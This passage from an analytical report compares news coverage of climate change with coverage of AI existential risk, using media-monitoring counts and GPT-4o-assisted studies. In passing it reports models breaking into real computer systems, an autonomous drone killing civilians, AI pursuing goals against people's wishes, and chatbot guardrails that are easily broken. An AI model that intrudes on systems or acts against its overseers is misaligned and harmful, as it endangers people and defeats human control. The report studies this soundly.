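| Media Matters | Minutes on three US networks | −35% | About −63% (2022) |

FAIR and Media Matters both want more climate coverage, so they have a reason to publicise a fall. But anyone can repeat a keyword search, and MeCCO also found a fall. The American fall was clearly steeper than the global one.

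Researchers at the University of Hamburg used a different archive, Factiva, to study ten American and nine German publications. Their paper *Addressing Misconceptions About News Media Coverage of Climate Change* puts climate change's share of news coverage at well below 3% in the United States and well below 2% in Germany. *Decreasing Climate Media Coverage in the United States and Germany*, also from the university, reports that the share has since dropped in most of the outlets they follow, more sharply in the United States.

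In Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* (2026), journalism researchers Suzannah Evans Comfort and Jill Hopke cite a preprint with a much lower estimate. It found that climate journalism made up 0.55% of reporting by top American news organisations, with only small changes over 40 years. The estimate may be lower because the definition is stricter, since a story can mention climate change without being climate journalism. If the preprint is right, the rises and falls in MeCCO's graph occurred within a very small part of the news.

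### How many stories a year is that?

Barten wrote in 2022 that a typical outlet ran dozens to hundreds of climate articles a year. Comparing this with FAIR's percentages requires knowing how many stories an outlet publishes, so the table uses three examples. A small local paper might publish five stories a day and a medium-sized outlet 20, while the biggest American newspapers put roughly 150 a day online.

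| Stories a day | Climate stories a year at 2.4% (2021) | At 1.3% (2025) | At 1.1% (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 24 | 20 |
| 20 | 175 | 95 | 80 |
| 150 | 1,314 | 712 | 602 |

At the 2021 rate, Barten's range fits the small and medium outlets well but is too low for the biggest papers. The numbers for small papers are probably too high because FAIR searched national outlets. In 2022, the five large newspapers that MeCCO follows mentioned climate change at more than twice the rate of other American outlets, most of which are local.

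As a rough check, MeCCO's own data show that those five papers published 362 articles mentioning climate change in November 2025, or about 72 each. Only May was lower in the first eleven months of 2025, so the five must have averaged more than 700 articles each over the year, even though coverage was falling. On television, ABC aired 34 climate segments in 2025, NBC 82 and CBS 85, which is "dozens" in each case.

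Barten's climate figure was therefore about right for 2022, and if anything low. By 2026 the same medium-sized outlet would publish fewer than half as many climate stories, and "dozens" would be more accurate than "hundreds".

### Summits and scientific reports

The UN holds a climate summit nearly every year, usually in November, and the most regular peaks in news coverage come during these summits. The 2021 record came during the Glasgow summit. In Africa and Latin America, coverage peaked a year later, during the summit in Egypt, according to Mooney. MeCCO's *The climate crisis intensifies* (2025) reported that worldwide coverage dropped 40% between November and December 2025, after the summit in Brazil.

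Schäfer, Ana Ivanova and Andreas Schmidt compared summits with other possible causes of coverage in *What drives media attention for climate change?* (2014). They counted newspaper articles in Australia, Germany and India from 1996 to 2010 and used regression to estimate how much each cause contributed to changes in coverage. International summits and the work of international campaign groups had stronger effects than the weather, and in two of the three countries weather and climate conditions made little difference.

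This is better evidence than matching peaks to events by eye, because several things often happen at once. In late 2009, for example, the Copenhagen summit began within weeks of "Climategate", when someone published emails stolen from climate scientists. Anthony Watts, a blogger who disputes mainstream climate science and whom MeCCO quotes, says the 2009 peak was "clearly due to Climategate". An annual count can't show which event caused the peak, and the summit is at least as likely a cause. Watts also attributes the 2007 peak to Al Gore's film, but the UN's climate panel (the IPCC) published a major report that year.

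The causes of the rise after 2018 are also hard to separate. The University of Hamburg researchers link it to protests, extreme weather and repeated warnings from the IPCC, but don't estimate how much each contributed. The IPCC published a widely reported study of 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, two months after Greta Thunberg began her school strike. In 2019, millions of people joined climate marches, and coverage reached its highest level up to then. The protests very likely helped, but newspapers were also hiring climate reporters at the time.

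Individual studies seem to drive much less coverage. A reporter at a large international outlet said in Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, A Quiet Media, A Silenced Majority* (2026) that the outlet had almost stopped covering new climate studies because "nobody was reading those stories". The reporter guessed that readers already knew the general picture.

### Politics

Even a climate summit gets little attention in a country whose leaders ignore it. The United States sent no official delegation to COP30 in Brazil in November 2025, and coverage in the five big American newspapers did not peak that month, although worldwide coverage rose slightly. The three broadcast networks gave the summit a combined two minutes, according to Media Matters' *Corporate broadcast news covered this year's COP30 global climate summit*. In 2021, President Biden attended the Glasgow summit, and American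 coverage reached its record high.

Donald Trump has had opposite effects on climate coverage at different times. During his first term, the big American papers increased their climate coverage, and his 2017 announcement that the country would leave the Paris Agreement was a major story. Media Matters found that 79% of broadcast climate coverage that year focused on what he or his administration said or did. In 2025, only 15% of climate segments mentioned his administration's climate actions, although it was cutting climate funding and weakening federal agencies. Even fewer, 6%, had mentioned Biden's climate policies in 2024. Broadcasters seem to find provocative remarks easier to cover than changes in regulations.

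Max Boykoff suggests that the second Trump administration produces so much news on so many subjects that it crowds out climate coverage. The journalists interviewed by Covering Climate Now added that reporters tend to cover what political leaders talk about, and Trump mostly mentions climate change to deny it.

The timing fits this explanation better for the United States than for the world. Worldwide, nearly three-quarters of the fall in coverage from 2021 to 2025 had happened by the end of 2024, before Trump returned to office. On the American sites FAIR studied, the share was probably around 1.9% in 2024, so more than half of the fall came in 2025.

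Fernández-Reyes suggests that coverage in Europe also fell because governments worried more about securing energy supplies than about emissions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and because conservative and far-right parties gained ground in the 2024 European elections. He thinks the war in Gaza displaced climate coverage in the Middle Eastern press. No one has tested these explanations as carefully as the effect of the summits, but they fit the regional pattern Mooney described in September 2025, when coverage had clearly declined in Europe, North America and Oceania but showed no similar trend in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

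### Extreme weather

Disasters can raise coverage quickly. American newspapers published 60% more climate articles in January 2025 than in December 2024, and American television coverage rose by 168%. MeCCO attributes these increases to both the fires in Los Angeles and the start of Trump's second term. In summer 2026, heatwaves and wildfires across Europe helped push worldwide coverage up 19% between June and July, according to MeCCO's *Uncharted territory* (2026). Coverage in European papers was 8% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, while coverage in every other region was lower.

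However, most reports of a disaster may not mention climate change. Media Matters examined 59 broadcast segments about the Los Angeles fires over two days and found that two mentioned it. The networks ran so many stories on the fires that the small fraction mentioning climate change still made January one of the year's busiest months for climate coverage. Boykoff thinks some journalists hesitate to link disasters to climate change because climate science has become so political.

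Hotter years don't reliably bring more coverage either. Coverage fell in both 2024, the warmest year on record, and 2025, the third warmest. Weather seems to affect coverage from week to week more than over several years. This agrees with what Schäfer and his colleagues found, but their data end in 2010, before scientists could say within days how much warming had contributed to a particular heatwave. Weather may have had a somewhat stronger effect on coverage since then.

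### Competition from other news

Climate stories compete with everything else that happened that day. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's research on climate communication, told DW that the competition includes sports, entertainment and "your kid saying they want ice cream". In June 2020, when many climate reporters had switched to covering the pandemic, the five American papers published only 297 articles mentioning climate change.

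The war with Iran had a similar effect in 2026. In March, stories with the words "Iran" and "war" made up 10.5% of American coverage, roughly ten times climate's share. The war was also about oil, so reporters could have connected the two subjects. That month, FAIR found 5,012 stories that mentioned Iran together with oil or gas prices, and only 219 of them also mentioned renewable energy or climate change.

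Competition from other news is harder to accept as the whole explanation for the recent decline because the decline has lasted so long. Coverage recovered within a year or so after 2020, but after 2021 it fell for four years in a row, while the main competing stories changed from Ukraine to Gaza to an American election to Trump. There is always other news, so editors who kept choosing it had presumably also come to see climate change as less urgent. Mooney thinks fatigue played a part, because neither individual countries nor the world as a whole had made much progress.

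He also warns against reading too much into a decline measured from a record year. The pandemic had delayed the Glasgow summit by a year, so 2021 may have included coverage that would normally have appeared in 2020. But the delay can't explain why coverage was lower in 2025 than in 2024.

### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described how the public loses interest in serious problems that nobody has solved. His essay *Up and Down with Ecology* was about pollution, and he called the pattern the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

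1. The problem exists and may be severe, but only experts and campaigners pay attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can fix the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Some get discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored, so interest declines while another issue enters its second stage.
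5. The problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals, but more than it had before the cycle began. The agencies and programmes created at the height of concern usually survive.

Downs thought this would happen to problems that directly hurt only a minority, that come from arrangements benefiting many people or a powerful few, and that aren't exciting enough to hold an audience. Climate change fitted the first two conditions quite well in 2007, but the first is less true after several summers of deadly heat.

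The curve matches Downs's description in some ways. Coverage rose sharply in 2007, stayed high until the Copenhagen summit ended in disappointment, and then dropped for years. It rose again from 2018 and has declined since 2021. Coverage in 2025 was still higher than in any year between the two surges, as his fifth stage would suggest, although it fell further in 2026. But the second surge was bigger than the first, which is more than an occasional revival. Downs didn't say when a revival should come or how large it should be, so almost any graph with a rise and a fall would fit his theory.

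His explanation, that coverage fell when the public lost interest, has less support than his description. About two-thirds of Americans said in 2026 that they were worried about climate change, and Yale's polls found that this share had stayed steady while coverage fell. Angus Foster, the BBC's climate editor, told Covering Climate Now that stories about wind turbine auctions and household heat pumps had recently drawn "huge audiences". France's public broadcaster replaced the usual forecast on its main evening news with a segment on weather and climate, and its ratings rose.

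Covering Climate Now exists to promote climate journalism, so it had good reason to collect encouraging examples. People can also tell a pollster they are worried about climate change and still skip articles about it. One journalist it interviewed said that as many people read or watched the outlet's news as before, but they were "just paying attention to other subjects". That sounds much more like Downs's fourth stage. Both accounts can be true if people are still worried about climate change but have read enough for now, and will read more only if a story tells them something useful.

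### What keeps climate in the news

Coverage fell after 2009 but never went back to almost nothing. Editors know months ahead when the next UN summit and IPCC report are due, so they can assign reporters and book flights. Governments make promises at each summit, and reporters can check on them before the next.

Reporters who cover only climate will look for climate stories even in a week when nothing dramatic has happened, and will keep asking editors to run them. In 2022 the Associated Press, NPR and the *Washington Post* expanded their climate teams. At CBS, the correspondent David Schechter and the producer Tracy Wholf ran 61 climate stories during 2025. CBS aired more climate coverage than ABC or NBC for five years in a row, and much of that lead may have depended on a few people.

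Journalists founded Covering Climate Now in 2019 because they thought the American press was nearly silent on climate change. At its start, 170 outlets pledged a week of climate coverage, according to BusinessGreen's *Covering Climate Now*. The project trains reporters, gives awards and circulates examples of good reporting. Pope (2026), in *A World on Fire Needs More Climate Reporting*, says that hundreds of newsrooms joined over the following years. Because Pope is one of the founders and coverage was already rising when the project began, it is unclear how much of the increase the project caused.

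One of its projects gave 21 newsrooms in poorer countries free access for a year to the climate stories of Agence France-Presse, the French news agency. The newsrooms ran 2,875 of them, an average of 137 each. Some probably replaced climate stories the newsrooms would have written themselves, but they ran so many that money seems to have been a bigger obstacle than lack of interest.

Many American newsrooms have since cut the climate jobs they created. In late 2025 CBS's owner, Paramount, dismissed most of the network's climate team, and in April 2026 CBS laid off the team's last reporter, according to Nieman Reports. The *Washington Post* cut 14 climate journalists in February 2026, 74% of the team, which would leave about five. NPR cut two of its ten climate positions in May and moved the other eight people to its national desk. Chase Cain, NBC's national climate reporter, left in March,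 worn out by having to persuade his bosses that his stories mattered. Some outlets still cover climate heavily, including the *Guardian*, the *New York Times*, the Associated Press and Bloomberg Green, according to Covering Climate Now.

These cuts came too late to have caused most of the decline since 2021, but they may make it harder to reverse. American newspapers still published 22% more climate articles in July 2026 than in June, so general reporters can evidently cover climate during a heatwave. But news organisations with climate or environment specialists are much more likely to connect extreme heat to climate change, according to research that Comfort and Hopke cite. Without a specialist, a newspaper may report a heatwave as ordinary summer weather, in which case MeCCO won't count the story.

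## How much news coverage does AI get, and how much of it concerns extinction?

About one news story in ten mentions AI, compared with about one in fifty for climate change. But the closest available estimate, covering January 2022 to October 2024, suggests that only 2% to 3% of AI articles mentioned existential risk. At that rate, climate change gets several times as many stories as existential risk from AI.

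### AI is ahead of climate change

In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Felix Simon, who researches AI and journalism at Oxford, used Media Cloud to search more than 1,600 English-language outlets. From January 2025 to June 2026, around 10% of all stories were about AI and around 2% were about climate change. These shares had changed little since he first ran the search at the start of 2026.

Simon found it "baffling" that climate change had "pretty much dropped out of the news". This slightly overstates the decline, because climate change never had a much larger share of the news, even in its record year of 2021. Its coverage has fallen since then, but most of the five-to-one gap comes from the growth of AI coverage.

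The gap is probably wider in the United States. FAIR's climate figures for American sites, reported in Truthdig, were 1.3% for 2025 and 1.1% for early 2026. If those sites mention AI as often as Simon's outlets do, they mention it eight or nine times as often as climate change.

Simon also looked for stories that mentioned both subjects and found that they made up only about 0.05% of the total. If the subjects were unrelated, about 0.2% of stories (10% of 2%) would mention both by chance. The actual figure is a quarter of that, even though reporters could easily connect the two through the large amount of electricity that AI data centres use. His combined search may have used narrower terms than the separate ones, which would explain part of the shortfall. Simon thinks the lack of such stories may help explain the result of a survey by his colleague Waqas Ejaz and others. In eight countries,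 only about a third of respondents thought the news media did a good job of explaining how AI could help against climate change or of investigating its impact.

### An estimate of the existential share

Simon counted every mention of AI, whether the story was about extinction or share prices. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, estimated how often AI articles mentioned different risks, including existential risk, in outlets from 27 countries. They started with GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, and searched for 41 AI-related terms in English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They then narrowed the collection in several steps:

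| Articles remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| Matched one of the 41 terms | 1,218,058 |
| Came from a national news outlet on Media Cloud's list | 235,636 |
| Came from an outlet with a usable rating of its politics | 163,314 |
| Had text the researchers could download | 42,853 |
| Described some effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 |
| Described a harm or risk | 16,312 |
| Described an existential risk | About 1,180 |

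The last three steps relied on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. It read each article and wrote a one-sentence summary of every harm, then sorted the resulting 47,731 summaries into categories. Existential risk meant the potential extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation because of AI, which is close to what existential-risk coverage means here.

Allaham and colleagues reported that 7.24% of the 16,312 articles about AI harms mentioned existential risk. Most AI articles described no harm, so this was only 2.8% of all 42,853 articles about AI.

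| Type of risk | Share of articles about AI harms | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, elections, deception) | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias) | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety (abuse, hate speech) | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because one article can describe several risks. The table leaves out six categories, such as errors and malfunctions, because GPT-4o was too unreliable at recognising them. Economic risks, which include job losses, appeared in about a quarter of the articles about harms, more than three times as many as existential risk did.

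Environmental harm came last, at 0.7% of AI articles. Simon found a fairly similar share, since his 0.05% of all stories works out to 0.5% of AI stories. Both searches suggest that reporters very rarely discuss AI and the climate together.

### How accurate is the 2.8%?

Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly. They found 38 that described existential risks. GPT-4o identified 95% of these, but a quarter of the summaries it labelled existential belonged in another category, according to the researchers. In total, it labelled about 48 summaries existential, compared with the researchers' 38. If it overcounted by the same proportion across all the summaries, about 2.2% of AI articles described existential risks. This correction is rough because it is based on only 38 examples.

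In the GPT-4o instructions printed in the appendix, the label for existential threats has a definition about unequal access to AI, apparently copied by mistake from the category above it. GPT-4o still found nearly all the right examples, so either it relied on the label or the mistake exists only in the printed version.

The search terms included "virtual reality", "driverless car" and "weapons system", which brought in articles with little connection to the AI systems people fear. A search for "AI" alone would leave out many of these, and the existential share would be somewhat higher. The researchers also could not download nearly three-quarters of the articles, largely because of paywalls. If paywalled newspapers run more business stories about AI, as seems likely, the existential share in the remaining articles is too high. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured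 either.

The figure of 2% to 3% is an average over busy and quiet months, so it could be wrong for any particular month. The period covered includes the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement were published and Hinton left Google, but also the eleven months before ChatGPT and the quieter months of 2024. It ends almost two years before Coxon resigned.

### Differences between countries and outlets

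Articles about harms mentioned existential risk most often in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, compared with 6.7% in North America and an even lower share in Africa. The Middle Eastern figure mostly reflects Israeli coverage, since 1,373 of the region's 1,488 AI articles came from Israel.

The researchers also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harms, and left-wing outlets in 6.8%. In Australia and New Zealand the right-wing figure was 23.1%, the highest anywhere, but it comes from very few articles (the published percentages are consistent with 3 out of 13).

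The same researchers examined six countries more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They again used GDELT and GPT-4o and covered the same period, so this study is not an independent check on the earlier one. They obtained the text of 31,252 AI articles, of which 12,385 described harms. This time they sorted the harms into seven categories from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology classification, none of which is specifically for extinction.

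The nearest category is "AI system safety, failures & limitations". It includes AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, but also chatbots that make mistakes and programs whose decisions nobody can explain. Its share of the articles about harms varied by country:

- Israel: 21.4%
- United States: 20.1%
- United Kingdom: 18.9%
- South Africa: 18.4%
- India: 14.8%
- Australia: 14.4%

Across the six countries, this category makes up 19% of articles about harms and 7.6% of all AI articles. Much of the category has nothing to do with extinction, so 7.6% is a generous upper estimate of extinction's share of AI coverage. The true share could in principle be higher, because a story about terrorists using AI to make a deadly virus would be counted under malicious use instead.

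Within this category, left-wing American outlets concentrated on what AI does badly, reporting, for example, that ChatGPT relies on "crude guardrails" that people can easily break. Right-wing outlets wrote more about AI with dangerous abilities that might wipe out humankind.

This doesn't mean that right-wing journalists are more worried. The American sample has 116 articles from NewsBusters, the site where Bonilla later accused ABC and NBC of spreading hysteria about AI. An article that ridicules the fear of extinction still mentions it, so a program that lists the risks in each article may count the article along with those that take the fear seriously.

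### Earlier studies of AI news

Before ChatGPT, researchers mostly studied what AI news stories were about and whether they were hopeful. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises several of these studies. Chuan, Tsai and Cho examined five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that business and technology were the main subjects. Garvey and Maskal looked at coverage from 1956 to 2018 and judged most of it positive.

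In 2017, Fast and Horvitz studied 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. They found a consistently optimistic tone, with rising hopes for health care and education, but also growing concern about losing control of AI, though apparently from a low level. Horvitz, the Microsoft research head, had said in 2015 that he didn't think such a loss of control would happen.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. A program searched them for danger-related "frames" (a frame is the kind of situation that a word or phrase evokes). The share of AI articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the frame for warnings became three times as common. But a warning that pupils will use ChatGPT to cheat counts as much as a warning about extinction, so these increases don't show how often extinction came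 up.

The result agrees with the larger study of 27 countries, in which 38% of AI articles described a harm. Two different methods suggest that around two-fifths of AI coverage mentions a danger. If so, existential risk is a small part of the coverage of AI's dangers, as well as of AI news overall.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the *New York Times*, the Dutch paper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Magalhães and Smit saw existential fears in these comparisons. They argued that the newspapers presented AI as unavoidable, and Magalhães thought this served big technology companies' interests.

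More recent work doesn't settle the question either. For *Perceptions of AI* (2026), the media-monitoring company CARMA analysed 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 major outlets in 45 markets. That is an average of 12 articles per outlet. At Simon's rate of 10%, an outlet with 100 stories a day would have published about 1,800 AI stories in those six months, so CARMA must have used a small sample. The topics it chose for closer study included military AI, a backlash among young people and the role of chief executives.

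### How large would the existential share have to be?

By Simon's figures, AI accounts for 10% of the news and climate change for 2%. One in five AI stories would therefore have to mention existential risk for it to get as much coverage as climate change.

An outlet that publishes 100 stories a day publishes 36,500 a year. At Simon's rates, about 3,650 of them mention AI and 730 mention climate change. The number about existential risk depends on its share of the AI stories:

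| Share of AI stories that mention existential risk | Existential stories a year | Climate stories for each existential one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 | 20 |
| 2.2% (27 countries, corrected for overcounting) | 80 | 9 |
| 2.8% (27 countries, as counted) | 102 | 7 |
| 7.6% (six countries, all AI safety and failure stories) | 277 | 2.6 |
| 20% (break-even) | 730 | 1 |

Climate change therefore gets around seven to nine stories for each one on existential risk from AI. Even if every story about an unreliable chatbot were counted as coverage of existential risk, climate change would still get more than twice as many stories.

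The calculation assumes that the existential share measured from 2022 to 2024 stayed the same in 2025 and 2026, the years of the coverage figures. The share could have fallen as AI spread into stories about schools, elections and the stock market, but it would have had to rise about sevenfold to reach the break-even point. The break-even point is lower in the United States because climate coverage is lower there. With FAIR's figures and AI at 10%, it is 13% for 2025 and 11% for early 2026, about four times the measured share.

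The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Barten's 2022 estimate of "a few articles per year". If three articles made up 2.8% of an outlet's AI stories, the outlet ran about 110 AI stories that year, or two a week, which is believable for a typical outlet before ChatGPT. A medium-sized outlet that publishes 20 stories a day would now run about 730 AI stories a year, around 20 of them on existential risk. So coverage of existential risk could have grown several times over without editors becoming more interested in it, simply because AI coverage grew.

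### Errors in the counts

Many stories that mention "AI" are barely about it. The researchers read 300 AI articles themselves and found that 77% described some effect of AI. GPT-4o found an effect in 67% to 76% of articles across the two studies. If a third of Simon's AI stories were only passing mentions, AI's share would fall from 10% to about 7%, which is still more than three times climate change's share, even with passing mentions of climate change still counted.

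A search for "AI" can return articles unrelated to artificial intelligence. Air India's flight numbers begin with AI, and Indian newspapers wrote at length about the crash of flight AI-171 in June 2025. A search engine that splits words at the hyphen would count those articles as AI coverage. Articles about the artist Ai Weiwei cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

Counts of climate coverage leave out heatwave reports that never mention the climate. A columnist counted weather stories as climate coverage in *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (The Spectator Australia, 2026), published four days before Coxon resigned. By the columnist's "unscientific count", the mainstream media carried 156 articles on hosepipe bans in one weekend, a dozen opinion pieces on bad wine harvests and at least 15 editorials on the climate. A report that a Russian drone had chosen its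 own target and killed three Ukrainian civilians got a few paragraphs in a few places.

The list is amusing but a poor comparison. Many articles on hosepipe bans tell people when they can water the garden and don't mention the climate. For AI, the columnist counted only the coverage of a single drone attack instead of all AI stories from that weekend, and the attack wasn't about extinction. Both choices made the gap look larger.

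Climate coverage would equal all AI coverage only if searches were missing four out of every five climate stories. Adding terms such as "climate crisis" changed MeCCO's Spanish count by only 12%. Counting weather reports could add far more stories, but the count would then no longer measure how often the news mentions climate change.

**Copies.** On 18 September 2026, the Fox News website published *BROADCAST BIAS* (Graham, 2026), a column complaining about the networks' "panic" over AI. The next day, the website of WFMD, a Maryland radio station, ran the same column (WFMD, *BROADCAST BIAS*, 2026). A keyword search that covers both sites counts it as two stories. Copies reach additional readers, so they belong in a count of what people can read, but not in a count of how many journalists chose the subject. Local sites also reprint climate stories from news agencies, and it isn't clear whether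 copies inflate the count more for AI or for climate change. The studies by Allaham and colleagues reduce the problem by including only national outlets.

Simon's search and both studies by Allaham's team covered only English-language news. The 27-country sample had no articles from Latin America, and about 43% of its articles came from the United States. MeCCO searches for climate stories in 14 languages, so its worldwide trend covers different news sources from Simon's AI figure. The six-country study wrongly lists Channel NewsAsia, a broadcaster in Singapore, as American, and the broadcaster's 123 articles make up about a quarter of the "least biased" American group.

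### The stories of September 2026

Searches in early December 2026 found no count of the AI extinction stories that followed Coxon's resignation, whether from Media Cloud, GDELT or the groups that monitor American television. Several people described the coverage without measuring it. Kurtz called it a "tidal wave" and thought "the sheer volume of coverage" had increased the sense of crisis. Graham criticised the presenters Savannah Guthrie and Tom Llamas of NBC and David Muir of ABC, and compared the coverage to earlier alarm about global warming. Both men wrote for Fox News and had reason to stress how much attention their competitors were giving the story.

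Front pages and lead stories are good evidence of how prominently editors placed AI. When ABC and NBC led their evening news with AI, millions of viewers saw that story first. But placement doesn't measure the amount of coverage. A programme has only one lead story, however many others it runs, and a newspaper can put AI on its front page and still publish more articles about climate change that week.

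Even a few prominent television items on AI can still be a lot compared with climate coverage. ABC's main evening programme spent nine minutes on climate change in all of 2025. If its lead items on AI ran for about three minutes each, three of them would have matched that.

Online and in print, a short wave of coverage has less effect on the yearly total. Suppose half of all AI stories mentioned existential risk for two weeks in September, and 2.8% did for the rest of the year. The yearly share would be about 4.6%, far below the 20% break-even point. The outlet with 100 stories a day would have published about 170 stories mentioning existential risk, compared with 730 on climate change. The September rate would have had to last about 19 weeks for the yearly share to reach 20%.

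Over a shorter period, the wave could easily have given existential risk more coverage than climate change. If AI and climate coverage continued at their usual rates, the same outlet would have published about 70 stories on existential risk and 28 on climate change during those two weeks. A monthly search of Media Cloud for AI together with words such as "extinction" and "loss of control" could show whether this happened and how quickly the share fell afterwards.

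## Why did AI existential risk get so little coverage for so long?

AI existential risk got little coverage largely because newspapers used to publish few stories about AI of any kind, so a share of 2% to 3% would have come to only a few articles a year. The small share still needs explaining, because few claims are as alarming as the claim that everyone might die. Reporters probably neglected the risk mainly because they rarely had an event to report, and because the AI companies they relied on for news usually talked about products.

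### News values

News values are the features of an event that lead journalists to pick it over others. In 1965 Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed twelve of them, in a study of how Norwegian newspapers had covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Their list included bad news, surprise, famous people, powerful countries, clarity, closeness to the reader and timing. Timing matters because a murder is over before the next edition, so a daily paper can report all of it, but a dam takes years to build, and newspapers mostly ignore it until it opens. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill later revised the list for British newspapers, and their versions include entertainment, conflict and how likely people are to share a story.

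Galtung and Ruge thought that a story with little of one news value needed more of the others to be reported. Extinction by AI had a great deal of some news values and almost none of the rest. No news could be worse, and Hawking and Musk made it famous. But it had no date or place, few people could explain clearly how it would happen, and nothing about it changed from one day to the next. A speech by Musk gave newspapers something that had happened since the last edition, but it was old news a week later.

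Lack of reader interest doesn't seem to explain the low coverage, at least from 2023. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, collected examples for Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Ian Hogarth's essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it came out. A *Guardian* journalist reported that worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as best-case ones. Writers tend to mention their successes, so these examples don't show how an average article on extinction would do, but an editor who only wanted clicks would have commissioned more of them.

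Kurtz, the Fox News columnist, made a similar point in *Apocalypse Now?* (Kurtz, 2025). He discussed a *New York Times* article in which Bengio said he had trouble sleeping, while Meta's AI chief predicted prosperity. Kurtz bet that people would remember "the guy who can't sleep" longer.

### No victims and no treaty

The most obvious difference from climate change is that there was no damage to photograph. A reporter covering climate change can stand in a flooded street and interview someone whose house was flooded, but for most of this period a reporter covering AI risk could only interview people with theories about it. That began to change in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. Two months later, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press explainer on the extinction debate, gave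 those incidents their own section.

Victims don't guarantee coverage, though. In *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE* (Prideaux, 2026), a newsletter writer describes a monthly gathering where some people were worried about friends caught in floods in Nepal, while others crowded around a phone to look at a meme about a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The second group may not have heard of the floods, which had already dropped out of the headlines. This is one person's anecdote, written in annoyance, but it agrees with better evidence. Schäfer and his colleagues found that weather made little difference to climate coverage in two of the three countries they studied. A flood in Nepal is also far from most English-language newsrooms, and closeness is one of the news values.

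Climate change also has a yearly UN summit and a scientific panel. AI had neither in 2022 but has since gained versions of both. Governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Paris in February 2025, and Bengio chairs an international scientific report on AI safety. Extinction warnings still got fairly little coverage between those summits, which suggests that official events alone aren't enough to sustain coverage.

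The AI meetings may have been too weak to attract much coverage. At a climate summit, governments argue over promises that reporters can check a year later. At the AI meeting in Paris, the American vice-president said he hadn't come to talk about safety. Hinton also pointed out in 2023 that people know what to do about climate change but not about AI. Without an agreed target, reporters can't easily write that a government has missed it.

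This explanation is also partly circular. Governments created the climate panel and the summits because they already took climate change seriously, partly as a result of news coverage. The lack of similar institutions for AI may be as much a result of the neglect as a cause of it.

### Experts who disagree

A climate reporter can cite conclusions that nearly all climate scientists accept, but AI researchers have no such agreement on extinction. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, but more than a third put it at 10% or higher. John Mecklin, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told CJR's *Q&A* (2023) that scientists and policy experts had "significant differences of opinion" about whether machine superintelligence would ever exist. As late as September 2026, the political analyst Ian Bremmer published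 a column titled *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (Bremmer, 2026).

Disagreement among experts often makes a subject more attractive to newspapers, because conflict is a news value, though an editor who can't tell which experts are right may prefer a different story. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the idea that humans contributed to warming and the idea that it was entirely natural. The newspapers had reported the dispute over climate change instead of ignoring the subject, and had made scientists look much more evenly divided than they were.

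Newspapers did the same when Musk and Zuckerberg quarrelled in 2017. So expert disagreement probably helps explain how reporters covered existential risk, but not so much why they rarely covered it.

### Science fiction

For years, the warning sounded like a film plot. Campaigners at PauseAI write in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that most people first respond with "ridicule, denial and disbelief". Journalists presumably react the same way, and they have a professional fear of looking gullible. The laughter at the White House briefing in 2023 suggests that a reporter who asked about AI existential risk risked ridicule.

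However, films also made the story easier to sell. Benj Edwards, who covers AI for Ars Technica, told Weiss-Blatt that "everyone has grown up watching sci-fi about AI taking over the world". A reader who has seen *The Terminator* already knows the idea, although the film's malicious robots misrepresent it. Weiss-Blatt also quotes a headline about "Evil Superhuman AI Robots".

Science fiction may have made the subject both less respectable and more popular. That could have reduced coverage in serious newspapers while increasing it in tabloids, but the available counts don't separate the two kinds of newspaper.

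### Whom reporters call

There is more research on who supplies AI news. The director of Oxford's Reuters Institute summarised it in 2024 in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (Nielsen). A team there led by J. Scott Brennen studied British coverage in 2018 and found that nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found that newspapers treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 studies from various countries, most of which described coverage as largely positive and focused on economics.

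Relying on companies as sources could easily keep extinction out of a story. A business reporter writing about a new product calls the company that makes it, and the company talks about the product. Bostrom or Russell would appear only if the reporter looked for a sceptic and had time before the deadline.

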